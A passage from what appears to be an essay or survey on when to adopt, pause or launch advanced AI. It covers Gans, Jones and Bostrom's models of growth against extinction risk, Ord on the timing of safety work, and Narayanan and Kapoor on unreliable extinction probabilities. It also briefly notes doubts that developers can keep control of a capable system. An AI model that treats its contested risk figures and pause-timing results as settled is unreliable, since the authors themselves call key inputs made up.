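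This result depends on people learning about the danger without using the technology much. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn mainly from real use. Delaying adoption then also delays the evidence, and the case for caution becomes a case for speed. His examples, given in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. A laboratory test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but it can't show what happens to a school when all its pupils have one.

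Gans's argument is convincing for these harms, but it supports a limited release better than a general rush. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of producing even one case, while a trial with 50,000 has a 99 percent chance. Expanding from 50,000 to 100 million users would teach regulators very little more about this fault and expose 2,000 times as many people to it. In a June 2024 article for Business & Finance, Gans recommended small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, while people can still limit the damage. A small trial would miss harms that appear only at large scale, such as the effect on wages when a whole industry automates.

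Learning from use works badly if the first failure leaves no chance to apply the lesson, or if the harm takes decades to become visible, as it did with leaded gasoline. Limiting adoption also does little to reduce danger inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the possible harm is human extinction. Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that using advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. He then calculates how long society should use it despite that risk.

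Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the cost of using AI for that year is 1 percent of the value of a year of life. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The cost is then 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should not use it at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and they lead to opposite decisions.

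Even at a risk of 1 percent a year, society should stop at some point, because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. The expected loss equals the gain when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to a person, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk of extinction.

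In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble that society takes when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate from other causes, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
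|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much satisfaction a person can get from consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk, because years of life are also what people would lose in a catastrophe. So the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on whether AI would extend life.

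In Jones's model, faster growth strengthens the case for using AI, while Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can be a reason for delay. The results differ because Jones holds the risk of extinction fixed however fast the economy grows, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model the damage grows with the technology. Jones writes that the AI that brings the greatest gains is also the most likely to be dangerous, and including this in his model would support more caution.

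Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the first is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added safety progress to the model. According to a correction in August 2025, an error in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice, so a small mistake in such a model can evidently change its practical conclusion.

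In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if nobody values future generations. In an early draft, he explains that spending nothing is better mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

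### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for accepting much larger risks. This surprised many readers, because his 2014 book had helped make the danger of superintelligence widely known. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that served people well could cure most of what kills them.

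He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. An average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.07 percent, and people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

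Waiting becomes attractive once research can reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. During that year, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying of something else and missing a launch that had an 80 percent chance of success, which is also a loss of 2 points. Because the gain and loss are equal, the best delay is short. The table gives Bostrom's results for several starting risks.

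| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are mostly in the middle of the table, because waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk. Even after a long wait, the remaining risk can be large. In the case with a delay of 9.4 years, the launch still has about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone when the wait ends.

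Bostrom writes that refinements don't overturn the basic result, but they can completely change the advice in a particular case. For example, if the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, society should launch now in the simplest version. If people also care 3 percent less about each further year into the future, it should wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, it should again launch now. If people are moderately averse to risk as well, it should wait 4.4 years.

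The choice of whose interests count matters even more. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. Suppose instead that a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year unless a successful launch removes them. Suppose also that the risk from launching is, as before, 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 29 years instead of 8 months, because waiting exposes humanity to a risk of 0.1 percent a year, rather than the 2.5 percent a year that Bostrom counted for an individual. At present rates, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years. Binder (2021) used a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. He also noted that people who care only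 about their own survival should be willing to accept even greater risks.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and reads his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as mostly favoring a rush. That is a fair reading of the paper's simple models. But Bostrom warns at the start of the forum version that any overall judgment would have to include other important factors, and he had originally planned to analyze the best timing for humanity's survival too.

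He advises moving quickly to build a capable system and then slowly to deploy it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive just after a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. In his illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for about a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then usually a few months to a few years long and comes right before full deployment.

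This argument for a late pause depends on the developer keeping control of the system during those months, and Christiano doubts that companies can do that yet. If he is right, having the system would be most dangerous during the same months when safety research is most productive.

When Bostrom also adds safety tests, the best plan no longer has a fixed launch date. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2. Both are examples of option value, and the gain exists only if the people in charge act on the test results.

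Who imposes a pause affects how it ends. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use part of its own lead to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it might become permanent without anyone having decided that it should, because the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date came around. An exemption for national security could also move the work into military programs that fewer people can inspect. Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't give probabilities for them.

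### Which work to do first

So far we have considered a single project with a fixed lead time. In practice, people choose among many kinds of work, some more useful early than others. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined this choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

His main reason for working late is that people can't see far ahead. The closer a danger is, the more they know about its form, and the less of their work turns out to be irrelevant. Several things favor working early. A field is easier to redirect while it is small. Some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring ten times as many people at the end can't replace ten years of steady work. Training others or raising money also multiplies what people can do later.

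Suppose a team of ten safety researchers can either start work now or first spend a year training ten more. With one year left, training first produces no research. With two years left, both choices give 20 person-years of research. With four years left, training first gives 60 and starting at once gives 40. Under Forecast B, with a 60 percent chance of arrival in the first year, the team should probably start work at once. Under Forecast A, it should train others first.

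Ord's advice is roughly to build up the effort early and to leave narrowly aimed work until the danger is near. Amodei's claim that researchers could have done little with a pause in 2023 illustrates how hard it is to see far ahead.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

All of these calculations need probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can supply the most important one, the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. They think any sensible person would ask for the evidence before acting on that forecast, and should do the same with forecasts of extinction from AI.

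A forecast of extinction by AI could be based on past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or anything close to it. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment. Forecasters can show good judgment by getting many ordinary predictions right, but this is weak evidence of how well they judge rare and unprecedented events. Two forecasters may have equally good records for decades even if one gives such events a 1 percent chance and the other gives them one in a million.

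Their objection matters in practice. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, about eight times lower. If H in the earlier example were smaller by the same factor, the gain from starting the three-year law under Forecast A would drop from 3.8 to about 0.5, which is less than the yearly cost of 1. The decision would then depend on which group the government believed.

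Supporters of using such numbers answer that a government can't avoid them, because if it declines to act, it is acting as though the risk were small, with no better evidence for that. Scott Alexander made a related argument earlier in 2024, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He thinks even a rough number is useful because it is clearer than a word like "unlikely", which one person may use for 1 percent and another for 30.

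These replies show that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but they don't improve the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that a government must give the people it restricts a reason they could accept, and that a stranger's hunch is not such a reason. This argument seems right for severe measures, such as a ban on publishing models. It is less persuasive for a duty to report accidents, which governments have imposed on many industries without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

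Officials can make some progress by asking how likely the danger would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. In the example with a harm of 1,000, a measure that costs 0.1 a year is worthwhile on both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures, and one that costs 10 is worthwhile on neither. The disputed probability matters only for measures with costs in between. Protection for whistleblowers probably costs little enough to be worthwhile on either figure. A long halt to frontier training would cost so much that its supporters have to argue about the probability.

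It also helps to separate the arrival of a capability from the catastrophe that might follow. Forecasters can compare their predictions about capabilities with what happened a year later, and so far those predictions have mostly been too cautious. The objection applies fully to predictions that a capable system will lead to disaster, for which nobody has a track record.

The dispute has mostly been about the probability of catastrophe, but the estimates of how well safety measures work are no better. The 0.2 in the example is made up, and Jones's draft uses a wide range of guesses for how much risk a given amount of spending removes. Nobody has measured how much any AI safety law reduces the chance of a disaster. If the true figure is near zero, starting early wastes money no matter how soon the danger arrives. Parts of a law's effectiveness can be tested, unlike the chance of extinction.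 A government could hire a team to try to steal a model from a company that follows the security rules and from one that doesn't, and compare how often the team succeeds.
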